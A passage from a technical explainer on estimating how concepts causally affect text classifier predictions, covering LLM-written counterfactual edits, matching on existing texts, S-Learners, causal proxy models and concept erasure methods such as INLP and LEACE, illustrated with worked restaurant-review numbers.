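Concepts that describe the writer cause a different difficulty. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit tweets as if someone of another age, gender or job had written them. In one tweet, a teenager complained about how her stepmother reacted when a man shouted at her. To make the writer a farmer, GPT-4 moved the incident "out in the fields" and changed "my stepmom" to "ma". The classifier's prediction for the edited tweet therefore depends on how GPT-4 portrays a farmer, and also on the change from stepmother to mother. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can introduce biases.

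### The smallest edit that flips a prediction

In work on explanations, the term "counterfactual explanation" is also commonly used for the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. *MiCE* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) searches for such changes in text. It trains T5 to fill gaps in texts so that they match a given label. To explain a prediction, it uses gradients to find the words that most influence the classifier, removes some of them, and uses T5 to fill the gaps to match a different label. It varies the share of words removed until it finds a small edit that changes the prediction.

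The editor may change any concept, as long as the predicted class changes. In the invented example, the classifier's prediction for the original review is "neutral", with a probability of 0.40. Suppose changing "Excellent" to "Incredible" gives 0.24 for "negative", 0.35 for "neutral" and 0.41 for "positive". This edit flips the prediction, although it raises the probability of "positive" by only 0.11, while making the waiter friendly raises it by 0.55. Conversely, in an enthusiastic review, making the waiter rude might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60. The prediction would still be "positive", so a search for edits that flip it would miss this large effect.

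Small flips can show a rejected applicant, for example, what would have led to a different decision. They don't rank concepts by their effects, and a very small flip may mainly show that the text was close to the boundary between two classes. Reber and colleagues draw the same distinction, since they want to estimate the average effect of an attribute over many pairs of texts.

Researchers have also asked language models to explain their own predictions in this way. A model that rated a patient as high-risk might write that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that the changes leading models proposed almost always flipped their predictions but were far larger than necessary. Asking for minimal changes didn't solve this, because smaller edits flipped the prediction less often. Convincing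 edits are therefore not evidence that a model can identify what its predictions depend on.

### Rewriting twice to cancel the editor's habits

Averaging many rewrites doesn't remove a mistake the editor makes every time. Reber and colleagues studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers, usually to guide its training. Their method also works for classifiers, since they too turn a text into numbers.

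Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The reward model they tested gives lower scores to misspelled text, but the first letter should not affect its scores. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it again began with a vowel. This second rewrite also had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

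Correcting typos would bias the estimate less if typos were equally common in both groups of reviews. The improved spelling makes the attribute under study look worse than it is when the rewrite removes the attribute, and better than it is when the rewrite adds it. These errors cancel in the average if they are equally large overall. They could not cancel in the experiment by Reber and colleagues, because only reviews beginning with a vowel had typos. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites became more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to 0.

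In another test, Reber and colleagues measured how much the length of a review affects the output of a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They expected an effect near 0. They selected film reviews to create an increasingly strong correlation between length and positive sentiment. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length. Single rewrites kept the estimate near 0, but it drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while double rewrites gave a stable estimate. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars.

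Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average under two assumptions:

- The editor's unintended changes don't depend on the direction in which it changes the concept.
- The model's reaction to these unintended changes simply adds to its reaction to everything else.

The editor from the earlier example, who also tones down the praise of the food in one review out of ten, shows what happens when the first assumption fails. If the second rewrite restores the praise of the service and leaves the remarks about the food unchanged, those remarks are the same in both rewrites and the mistake cancels out. If the second rewrite also restores the praise of the food by making the whole review friendlier, the two rewrites differ in both concepts. The method then estimates an effect of 0.06 for the service, even though the classifier ignores it. Editors that let their opinion of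 one concept influence what they write about others, as people do, would produce this error.

Double rewriting also leaves the original text out of the comparison. When asked only to make a review begin with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When asked to reverse the change, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the unintended breakup, so it does little harm to an average effect. But someone trying to explain the prediction for the original review would be comparing two versions of a slightly different story.

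### Reusing the generator's sampling noise

When a language model writes a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position and draws one at random. If it is asked for a second text with one concept changed, it draws again, so the new text will also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by keeping the randomness fixed across both texts.

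They use a standard way of drawing a token, the Gumbel-max trick. The program takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds an independent random number from a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and chooses the token with the highest total. Each token then wins exactly as often as its probability requires:

next token = the token w with the highest log p(w) + u(w)

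Suppose the next word about the lobster can be "superb", "tasty" or "good":

| | "superb" | "tasty" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise u | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Original probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | −0.59 | **0.20** | −1.31 |
| Probability after a small shift | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | −0.41 | **0.01** | −1.60 |
| Probability after a large shift | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | **−0.12** | −0.90 | −2.00 |

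The original word is "tasty". If changing the service shifts the probabilities only slightly, the same noise produces "tasty" again, while a fresh draw would give a different word three times out of four. With the same noise, the word changes only if the probabilities shift enough, so differences between the two texts are consequences of the intervention.

Nobody has recorded the noise behind an existing text, but the text limits its possible values, because the chosen token at every position must have had the highest sum of log probability and noise. The algorithm draws a value for this highest sum, then a lower one for every other token, and subtracts the log probabilities to obtain the noise. It then generates the new text with this noise. Many sets of noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives several possible counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues can keep the original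 values because they built the process that produced their texts.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changes to a language model itself. They let unmodified models continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then worked out what each modified model would have written with the same noise. Most of the sentences had nothing to do with the changes, so ideally their continuations would have stayed the same. The most precise technique was MEMIT, which edits a model's parameters to change a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Even so, the edit distance between the original and the new text (the number of edits needed to turn one into the other) was typically 10 to 15 per cent of the length. Training a model to follow instructions altered more substantial details, such as one man's sport, which changed from weightlifting to squash.

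The researchers also examined 75 sentences that did place the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6 per cent of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Some other details changed too, as in one sentence where the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became "Pope Hadrian". Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model has learned between places and other facts. But the changes could be reasonable consequences of the new location, as a museum in Rome is more likely to have been founded by a pope. Whether they count as errors depends on whether one wants to measure the direct or the total effect of the location.

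These measurements show how small shifts in probability can spread through a text, since each new word affects the probabilities of all later ones. They concern edits to the model that generates the text, so they don't show how often a prompted rewrite changes too much.

The method can also set particular words and keep the model unchanged, which is closer to changing a concept in a review. A text written by a person would have to be treated as if a language model had produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) works with student writing and uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text resembles the original. But the noise is tied to positions in the text, so if the new version needs an extra word early on, every later word gets its neighbour's noise.

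The probabilities alone don't determine the counterfactual either. Another way of drawing tokens could have the same probabilities before and after every intervention and still turn the same original into a different text. The same problem arose with the two populations of restaurant guests, where the average effect was the same but the individual effects differed. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of noise by its simplicity and its long use in models of human decisions. That makes it a reasonable convention, but no experiment on the generator's outputs could confirm it.

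### Checking the edited texts

An analyst who has a set of edited texts needs to know whether the target concept changed, whether the concepts held fixed stayed the same, and whether someone could plausibly have written the result. The usual automatic measures answer these questions poorly. *iFlip* (2026) describes three of them:

- The label flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes after the edit.
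- Semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that a separate model computes for the original and the edited text.
- Perplexity measures how surprising a language model, here GPT-2, finds a text. It is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)) for a text with n tokens, so a value of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

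The flip rate suits edits that are meant to flip a prediction, but for concept edits it confuses the quality of the edit with the result of the experiment. If a classifier does not use the service in its predictions, even perfect edits of the service will never flip them, and an analyst who selected edits by flip rate would keep those that had accidentally changed the food. Similarity does not distinguish intended from unintended changes. It also penalises long edits, although measuring a concept's total effect may require rewriting half the review. Low perplexity is evidence of fluency but not of coherence, as in the example of the film with a rating of 2 and the highest praise.

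Gat and colleagues use a more direct check when they generate texts to train their matching method. They train a small model for each concept on labelled reviews, then discard a rewrite if one of these models detects a change in a concept that should have stayed fixed. Such a model can learn the correlations in its training data. In the restaurant archive, a model meant to detect praise of the service could reach 90 per cent accuracy from the remarks about the food alone. It would reject a correct edit that criticises only the service and accept an incorrect one that criticises both. The analyst should therefore test it on reviews that praise one and criticise the other.

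Language models can check edits too. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* lists every concept in the prompt with an instruction to keep or change it, and asks the editing model to comment on any contradictions its edit has caused. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation*, a second model checks the rewrite against the original text and the requested change. A stronger model corrects a failed rewrite once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. Discarding again narrows the range of texts the average covers, because texts that are hard to edit, such as those with irony or closely connected concepts, probably drop out more often.

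Most model-written edits seem to pass human inspection, but a noticeable minority don't. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, has a language model remove a suspected shortcut from a text without changing the text's correct label. A human reviewer examined 100 of these edited texts, half from a task about inference between sentences and half from online comments. The model had removed the shortcut in 98 and preserved the correct label in 94. Five of the six label errors were in the inference task, where small changes in wording can decide whether one sentence still follows from another. The 100 texts had already passed a check by another language model, so the failure rate before filtering was probably higher. Because only one person reviewed them, we also don't know how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

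*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used language models to alter the reasoning in research papers, then tested whether automatic reviewers detected the changes. Annotators judged 88 per cent of the changes to the papers' logic correct and 91.3 per cent plausible. They disagreed most about edits to conclusions and findings, partly because they weren't sure whether inserting a word such as "significant" changed a claim. These percentages may not carry over to reviews, which are shorter and less tightly argued, but the cause of the disagreement would. An automatic check can't settle whether a concept has changed when two people can't agree on it.

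Whether a failure rate of 6 per cent matters depends on the size of the measured effect. As the example of the toned-down praise showed, a few faulty edits can reverse the ranking of two concepts with small effects. Shin and Sala (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *VoirDire*, which uses rewrites to find biases shared by panels of language models that grade texts. Even though they keep only rewrites that pass automatic checks, their estimates are accurate only if the remaining errors are small compared with the effect.

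## Estimating effects from texts that already exist

Having a language model write new texts is not always practical. A service may need explanations for thousands of texts a day, a hospital may not be allowed to send its records to an outside company, and a rewrite can go wrong without anyone noticing. The alternative is to use the archive, which already contains reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it. Gat and colleagues timed both approaches on texts of 50 tokens, using ten rewrites or ten archive texts for each review:

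| Source of the comparison texts | One review (seconds) | 100 reviews (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, searched by vector similarity | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Archive, searched by predicted concept labels | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Rewrites by fine-tuned T5 | 1.03 | 102.2 |
| Rewrites by ChatGPT | 2.95 | 295.3 |

For 100 reviews, the fastest search is about 1,000 times faster than rewriting with ChatGPT. This somewhat overstates the advantage of searching, because the rewriting times grow in exact proportion to the number of reviews, and running several requests at once would shorten them. The search times also leave out the training that some search methods need. But a search doesn't depend on the classifier, so its results can help explain any number of classifiers.

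### Matching step by step

Suppose a review praises both the food and the service, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.80. To estimate what the score would have been if the review had criticised the food, matching takes four steps:

1. Choose a pool of candidate texts with labels for the food, and keep only those that criticise it.
2. Define similarity, a number for how closely a candidate resembles the review in the respects that should stay the same.
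3. Retrieve the K most similar candidates, m₁ to m_K.
4. Run the classifier on them, subtract the score of the original review x from each result, and average the differences:

estimated ICaCE = (1/K) Σ [f(mᵢ) − f(x)]

Suppose K = 3 and the matches score 0.30, 0.45 and 0.36. The differences are −0.50, −0.35 and −0.44, so the estimated effect is their mean, −0.43.

Suppose the pool lacks the third match, and the search instead returns a review that also criticises the service and scores 0.12. The third difference becomes −0.68 and the estimate −0.51. If the service is the only relevant difference between the two candidates, 0.08 of the estimated effect of the food is actually due to the service.

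With ten matches, a fault of this size in one match would shift the estimate by only 0.024. But adding matches doesn't help if most of them have the same fault. In the restaurant archive from the earlier sections, 90 per cent of the reviews that don't praise the food don't praise the service either. Matches drawn at random from these reviews would usually change both concepts, and averaged over the whole archive they would reproduce CONEXP.

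Each additional match is also less similar to the text being matched than the one before. When Gat and colleagues explained a DistilBERT classifier with their own matching method, the error fell until the number of matches, K, reached about 20, and then rose. At K = 100 it was as large as with a single match.

To estimate an average effect, the analyst repeats the procedure for every text. The analyst matches each review that criticises the food with one that praises it, and each review that doesn't mention the food with one of each kind. Starting only from reviews that praise the food would give the average effect for that group, which can differ from the average for all reviews.

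### What counts as similar

The simplest definition uses concept labels. Approx, a baseline from Abraham and colleagues, picks a random text from the candidates that have the desired value of the concept under study and the same labels as the original on all other concepts. Gat and colleagues give the example of changing the service to positive in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", where a match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The meal is different, but both reviews praise the food and the ambiance and neither mentions noise. New texts have no concept labels, so Approx relies on classifiers trained to predict them.

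Abraham and colleagues list Approx among the methods that don't control for confounding concepts, whereas Gat and colleagues say it controls for all three of the other concepts. The second description seems right, since the back-door formula requires holding labelled confounders fixed. But the labels are coarse, so a review that calls the lobster decent and one that calls it the best in the country may both count as praise. Finer labels would make matches scarcer, and Gat and colleagues' pool of about 730 reviews already averaged only nine per combination of labels. Some combinations may have none.

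A second definition compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. An embedding can be the average of the vectors that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, computes for a text's tokens, or it can come from a Sentence Transformer, a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The best match is the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the original's. This definition would favour another review about lobster, and it requires labels only for the concept under study.

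However, similarity in a general embedding does not depend on the causal graph. The embedding may rank a lobster review that does not mention the decor above a pizza review that agrees on every other concept. It also treats confounders and mediators alike. Among reviews that criticise the food, those closest to a review that praises it may be the mildest, which would make the estimated effect too small.

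Fine-tuning the encoder to predict the star rating makes the embedding emphasise what matters for sentiment, but it also brings together reviews with the same rating. A good match should usually have a different rating, because the rating would probably have been lower if the food had been bad. In the extreme case, where the embedding contained only the classifier's score, the best of the three matches above would be the one that scored 0.45, and the estimate would shrink from −0.43 to −0.35. Such a match may also contain praise for something else that makes up for the bad food, as in the earlier example of the three-star reviews. This doesn't rule out fine-tuned encoders, since Toker and colleagues got their best overall results by matching on representations from a model fine-tuned on the dataset.

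Medical researchers often match patients on the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given characteristics such as age. Gat and colleagues tried a version for text, in which a classifier uses the whole review to estimate the probability that it has the new concept value. A classifier can usually identify a text's concept values from the text itself, so this probability is close to 0 for the original and close to 1 for most candidates. The nearest candidates are then those whose actual food label the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and they needn't resemble the original in any other way.

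### An embedding space trained with counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues train an encoder specifically for matching. For each training review and each concept to be changed, they collect four kinds of text. For the review of the lobster and the rude waiter, with the service changed to positive, their examples are:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
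| Valid match | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Wrong counterfactual | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Invalid match | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

ChatGPT writes up to ten counterfactuals per review, as well as wrong counterfactuals, which change a concept that should have stayed fixed. The valid and invalid matches are existing reviews, sorted by whether their predicted labels agree with the original's on the concepts to hold fixed. The causal graph determines which concepts to hold fixed, so it affects the embedding through the choice of examples.

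Training uses a contrastive loss, which is small when the original x is closer to a preferred text p than to a less preferred text n:

L(x, p, n) = −log [ exp(s(x, p)/τ) / (exp(s(x, p)/τ) + exp(s(x, n)/τ)) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly small differences count. If the similarity is 0.9 for p and 0.7 for n, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the two similarities lowers the fraction to 0.12 and raises the loss to 2.13, so training moves the vectors to correct the order. At each step, the program draws one text of each kind and adds up the losses for all six pairs. The intended ranking, from highest to lowest, is counterfactual, valid match, wrong counterfactual, invalid match. Wrong counterfactuals rank above invalid matches because they keep the original's style.

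Once training is complete, producing an explanation requires no language model. The encoder turns the new review into a vector and compares it with the candidates' stored vectors. Increasing the pool from 250 to 1,000 candidates did not measurably change the time this takes.

Gat and colleagues also trained versions without some of these ingredients. They measured each version's error as the average distance between its estimates and the effects found with human-written edits. On the ordinary pool of reviews, every version had an error between 0.65 and 0.67, even one trained without any counterfactuals. When they added wrong counterfactuals to the pool, the full method's error rose to 0.70. The error of a version trained without wrong counterfactuals rose to 0.83, because it selected the wrong counterfactuals over valid matches. An ordinary archive rarely contains near-copies of a review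 with one concept changed, so the more elaborate parts of the training may help little there.

The contents of the pool mattered far more. Adding the human-written counterfactuals reduced the full method's error from 0.65 to 0.13, so an analyst with a limited budget might gain more from a larger or more varied pool than from a better measure of similarity. Concept labels are a less serious obstacle, since training worked equally well when ChatGPT predicted them without being given any examples.

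### The S-Learner

The S-Learner summarises how the classifier's output varies with the concept labels, instead of looking for similar texts. It fits a single regression model (hence the S) to the whole archive. Abraham and colleagues use a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labels of all concepts. To explain a review, one predicts the output from its labels, changes the label under study, predicts again, and subtracts the first prediction from the second.

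The earlier restaurant classifier uses only the food. Food and service agree in 90 per cent of reviews, but the other 10 per cent let the regression separate their effects. Reviews that praise only the food score 0.8, and those that praise only the service score 0.2. The regression therefore assigns no effect to the service, whereas CONEXP gave 0.48. If food and service always agreed, a regression that assigned half the effect to each would fit the data just as well.

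The S-Learner needs only the labels and the classifier's outputs, and it fits quickly. But it estimates the same effect for all reviews with the same labels, whether the reviewer calls the waiter polite or the kindest person they have ever met. Its explanations of individual predictions therefore miss any differences between reviews that the labels don't record.

### Causal Proxy Models

A Causal Proxy Model replaces the regression with a neural network that reads the text itself. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train this network, the proxy P, on two tasks at once. Given an original text x, P should give the same output as the explained model f. Given x and a description of a concept change, it should give the output that f gives for the counterfactual text x̃:

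loss = weighted sum of CE(f(x), P(x)) and CE(f(x̃), P(x, C → c′))

CE, the cross-entropy, measures how poorly P's class probabilities fit those of f. Training changes the proxy but not f. In the simpler version, the description is a token added to the end of the text. Each change, such as "service becomes positive", has its own token. To explain a new review, one appends the token for a change, and the proxy predicts what f would output if the review were changed that way. This step needs neither a counterfactual nor a match.

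The second version reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept instead of using an extra token. To change a concept, it replaces that part with the values the proxy computes for any other text with the desired concept value. Because the proxy gets information about the change only through this part, training forces it to store the concept there.

Wu and colleagues used 19,684 training pairs with human edits and 74,574 in which an existing review with the right labels served as the counterfactual. Using the second set is essentially applying Approx during training. The proxy should learn less about individual texts from these pairs. Each review is paired at random with one that has the right labels, so apart from those labels, nothing in the original helps predict f's output for its partner. The proxy can therefore do no better than predict roughly the average output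 for those labels, as a flexible S-Learner would. A human edit keeps most of the original's wording, so the proxy can learn how the effect varies from text to text.

Gat and colleagues regard having to train a new proxy for every explained model as a major disadvantage. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original model, since it makes ordinary predictions about as well as the original. The proxy's explanations would then describe its own behaviour, but this wouldn't help someone who has to explain decisions the original model has already made.

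### When a confounder has no label

Suppose nobody has labelled the food in the restaurant archive, and an analyst wants to estimate the effect of the service on the classifier that uses only the food. Approx has no other concept to match on, and the S-Learner's regression contains only the service. Both give 0.48, the same as CONEXP, although the direct effect is 0.

Embeddings can do better because the remarks about the food are still in the text, so a very similar review will probably agree on them. But nothing guarantees this, and the trained embedding may even learn the opposite, because without a food label, reviews that disagree about the food count as valid matches during training. A proxy trained on human edits can learn the correct answer if the editors didn't change the remarks about the food, but one trained on matched pairs will learn the same error as Approx.

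### When a concept classifier makes mistakes

Incorrect labels cause a milder form of the same problem. In Abraham and colleagues' tests, classifiers that predicted the concept labels reached F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.88 when trained only on reviews from different originals. Suppose that the food label in the restaurant archive is wrong for a random 10 per cent of reviews and the service label is always right. Both labels then match the review's actual view of the food 90 per cent of the time, so the S-Learner splits the food's effect equally between them. For a review labelled as praising both, it estimates that losing either kind of praise would lower the score by 0.29, whereas the true direct effects are 0.6 for the food and 0 for the service. Approx makes the same error on average, because among reviews labelled as praising the food, those that criticise the service are more likely to have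 a wrong food label.

An error in the label of the concept under study affects every matching method. If the third match in the first example actually praised the food and scored 0.78, the estimate would shrink from −0.43 to −0.29. An analyst could find this error by reading the retrieved texts, which is an advantage of matching over a regression or a proxy. The analyst can also have people check the labels of a few hundred texts and correct the concept classifier where it fails.

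### When no similar text exists

Approx finds no match if the required combination of labels is missing from the pool. The analyst then has to leave out the text, so the average covers only texts that have a match. An embedding search always returns a match, even if the nearest candidate is very different. In one test, Gat and colleagues explained classifiers that detect whether a tweet supports or opposes something, and allowed only candidates about other subjects, so a tweet about feminism could be matched with one about climate change. The trained embedding did only slightly better than a general one in this test. Setting a minimum similarity would exclude the worst matches, but the analyst could then explain fewer texts.

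The S-Learner estimates effects even for combinations missing from the data, by assuming that effects combine in the same way everywhere. Suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to reviews that praise both food and service and 0.2 to all others, and the archive contains no review that praises only the service. Reviews that praise only the food score 0.2, like those that praise neither, so the regression attributes the whole difference between 0.2 and 0.8 to the service. For a review that praises both, it predicts that criticizing the food instead would not change the score, although the score would fall to 0.2. A proxy can make a similar error when its training pairs don't include the combination, and the error isn't visible in its output. In this example, an analyst would have to write at least a few reviews that praise only the service and run the classifier on them.

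## Removing a concept from the model's representation

Some concepts are hard to edit in a text or match on. Feder and colleagues give the example of a doctor's wordy style in a patient's notes. Replacing long words with short ones might also change the medical content. Concept erasure leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the classifier's internal representation of the text. One then runs the rest of the network on the altered vectors and records how the prediction changes.

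### What a probe can and can't show

Before researchers can remove a concept from a representation, they have to find it there. They usually do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal vectors, without changing the network itself. If the probe does much better than always guessing the concept's most common value, the vectors encode the concept.

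A probe may find a concept in a network's representation even if the network doesn't use it. The restaurant classifier from the earlier sections gives each review a score of 0.2 + 0.6F. Suppose it represents a review by two numbers, F for praise of the food and S for praise of the service, each 1 or 0. A probe can read praise of the service from S without error, although the classifier ignores S. Even if the representation contained only F, a probe could correctly guess whether a review praises the service for 90 per cent of reviews, because the two kinds of praise usually occur together.

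*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which probes beat chance on labels that were linguistically meaningless noise. The paper's remedy is to remove whatever the probe finds and test whether the network gets worse at its task.

### One projection by hand

The simplest way to remove a concept is to delete one direction from the vector. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

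h′ = h − (h · w) w

Let h be (3, 4) and w be (1, 0). The product h · w is 3, so h′ is (0, 4). Suppose the classifier's last step computes the logit 0.5h₁ + 0.2h₂ and converts it into the probability of "positive" by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). The logit falls from 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 to 0.8, and the probability from 0.91 to 0.69. The concept's estimated effect under this projection is therefore 0.22.

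This is a real effect of deleting the direction, but whether it is the effect of the concept depends on what else lies along that direction. Suppose the concept is praise of the service, but only 1 of the 3 units in h₁ comes from it and the other 2 come from praise of the food. Removing only the praise of the service would give (2, 4), a logit of 1.8 and a probability of 0.86. Its effect is then 0.05, less than a quarter of the effect measured by the projection.

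The projection also sets h₁ to 0, which may be an unusual value. If h₁ averages 1 over all reviews, one could set it to 1 instead, and the probability would then be 0.79 and the effect 0.12. Removing a concept means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement affects the result, as the choice of baseline does in Integrated Gradients.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a network can spread a concept over many. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step above. It trains a linear probe, projects all vectors so that this probe can no longer tell them apart, trains a new probe on the result, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing the concept's most common value.

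Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the vectors of 15,000 words with strong male or female associations. A linear probe identified the gender of every word before the procedure and of 49.3 per cent afterwards, which is about chance. Removing ten directions learned by INLP lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. A small neural network could still recover the gender of 85 per cent of the words after the full procedure. INLP therefore suits the last step of a classifier, which is usually linear. If it is applied earlier in the network, later layers might still find the concept and use it.

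In the restaurant example, INLP removes too much. The first probe uses S, so the first projection deletes S, which is correct and leaves the scores unchanged. But a second probe can still predict the service from F with 90 per cent accuracy, so INLP deletes F as well. Every review then scores 0.2. For a review that praises the food, the apparent effect of the service is 0.6, although the classifier does not use the service.

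*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as the 35 rounds of projection used on the word vectors. It also did less damage to the similarities between other words.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the first experiment the word was visible in the input, and BERT was right 94 per cent of the time.

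Any large change to the vectors could make BERT worse, no matter what information is removed, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe before removal | Most common label | Words, property removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
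| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the drop in performance after removal was only about 0.09. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone is enough to refute the idea that a network must use any information a probe can detect.

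The control matters most in the first row. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, so only about 5 points are specific to the property. Random removal did so much damage because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 directions leaves little information. INLP removed that many partly because there are 41 relations and each round removes one direction per label. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger, since random removal did far less damage there.

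Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In their second experiment, which hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, slightly more than removing random directions did. The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries therefore applies only to one layer and one way of posing the task.

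INLP may remove a correlated property along with the intended one, and a comparison with random directions can't detect this. To test for it, Elazar and colleagues give the network the correct label of the removed property, retrain its last step and check whether accuracy recovers. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74 per cent, so those projections had probably removed other information too.

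A full recovery is less convincing because the property can stand in for whatever it correlates with. In the restaurant example, INLP deletes both numbers. If one then supplies the service label and retrains the last step, the classifier can predict the food from the service and recover 90 per cent of its original outputs. An analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the original outputs depended on the service.

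### When the probe learns the wrong direction

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that even the first projection can go wrong. They consider a classifier that predicts a person's profession, with gender as the concept to remove. They set up the most favourable conditions possible, in which one part of the representation contains only gender, another contains only profession, and a probe can predict gender perfectly from the gender part alone.

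The probe may still use the profession part. Common training methods favor a boundary with a wide margin, meaning that the nearest examples lie far from it. If profession agrees with gender in those examples, tilting the boundary towards profession widens the margin. The probe's direction then mixes gender and profession, even though the probe is no more accurate.

Removing the wrong direction can make a classifier depend on gender when it previously ignored it. Suppose the first number in a vector represents profession and the second represents gender, and the classifier predicts "surgeon" whenever the first number is positive. It then predicts "surgeon" for two people with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2), regardless of gender. The right direction to remove is (0, 1), but suppose the probe has learned (0.6, 0.8). Projection turns the first vector into (−0.32, 0.24) and the second into (1.6,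 −1.2), so the classifier now predicts "surgeon" only for the second person.

Under amnesic probing, the changed predictions would count as evidence that the classifier had been using gender, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly criticise the method for this. Further projections can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can shrink the vectors to zero.

They report experiments on a synthetic task and on real text, including sentiment and inference between sentences. The more strongly the concept correlated with the task, the more information about the task INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing. When they started from a classifier that didn't use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, however strong the correlation was.

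### Removing as little as possible

*LEACE* (2023) avoids repeated probing. It relies on the theorem that the average vector is the same for every value of a concept exactly when no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. With such a loss, replacing each vector with the average of all vectors with the same concept value never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If these averages are equal, the replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

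Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE finds the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Computing the edit requires only averages and covariances, not training. *LEACE* also describes a version for deep networks that applies the edit to every layer in turn, so that later layers can't easily reuse what an earlier one still contains.

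For the restaurant reviews, LEACE removes the concept of service by replacing S with 0.5 and F with F − 0.8(S − 0.5).

| The review praises | Share of reviews | F after LEACE | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and service | 45% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Only the food | 5% | 1.4 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Only the service | 5% | −0.4 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

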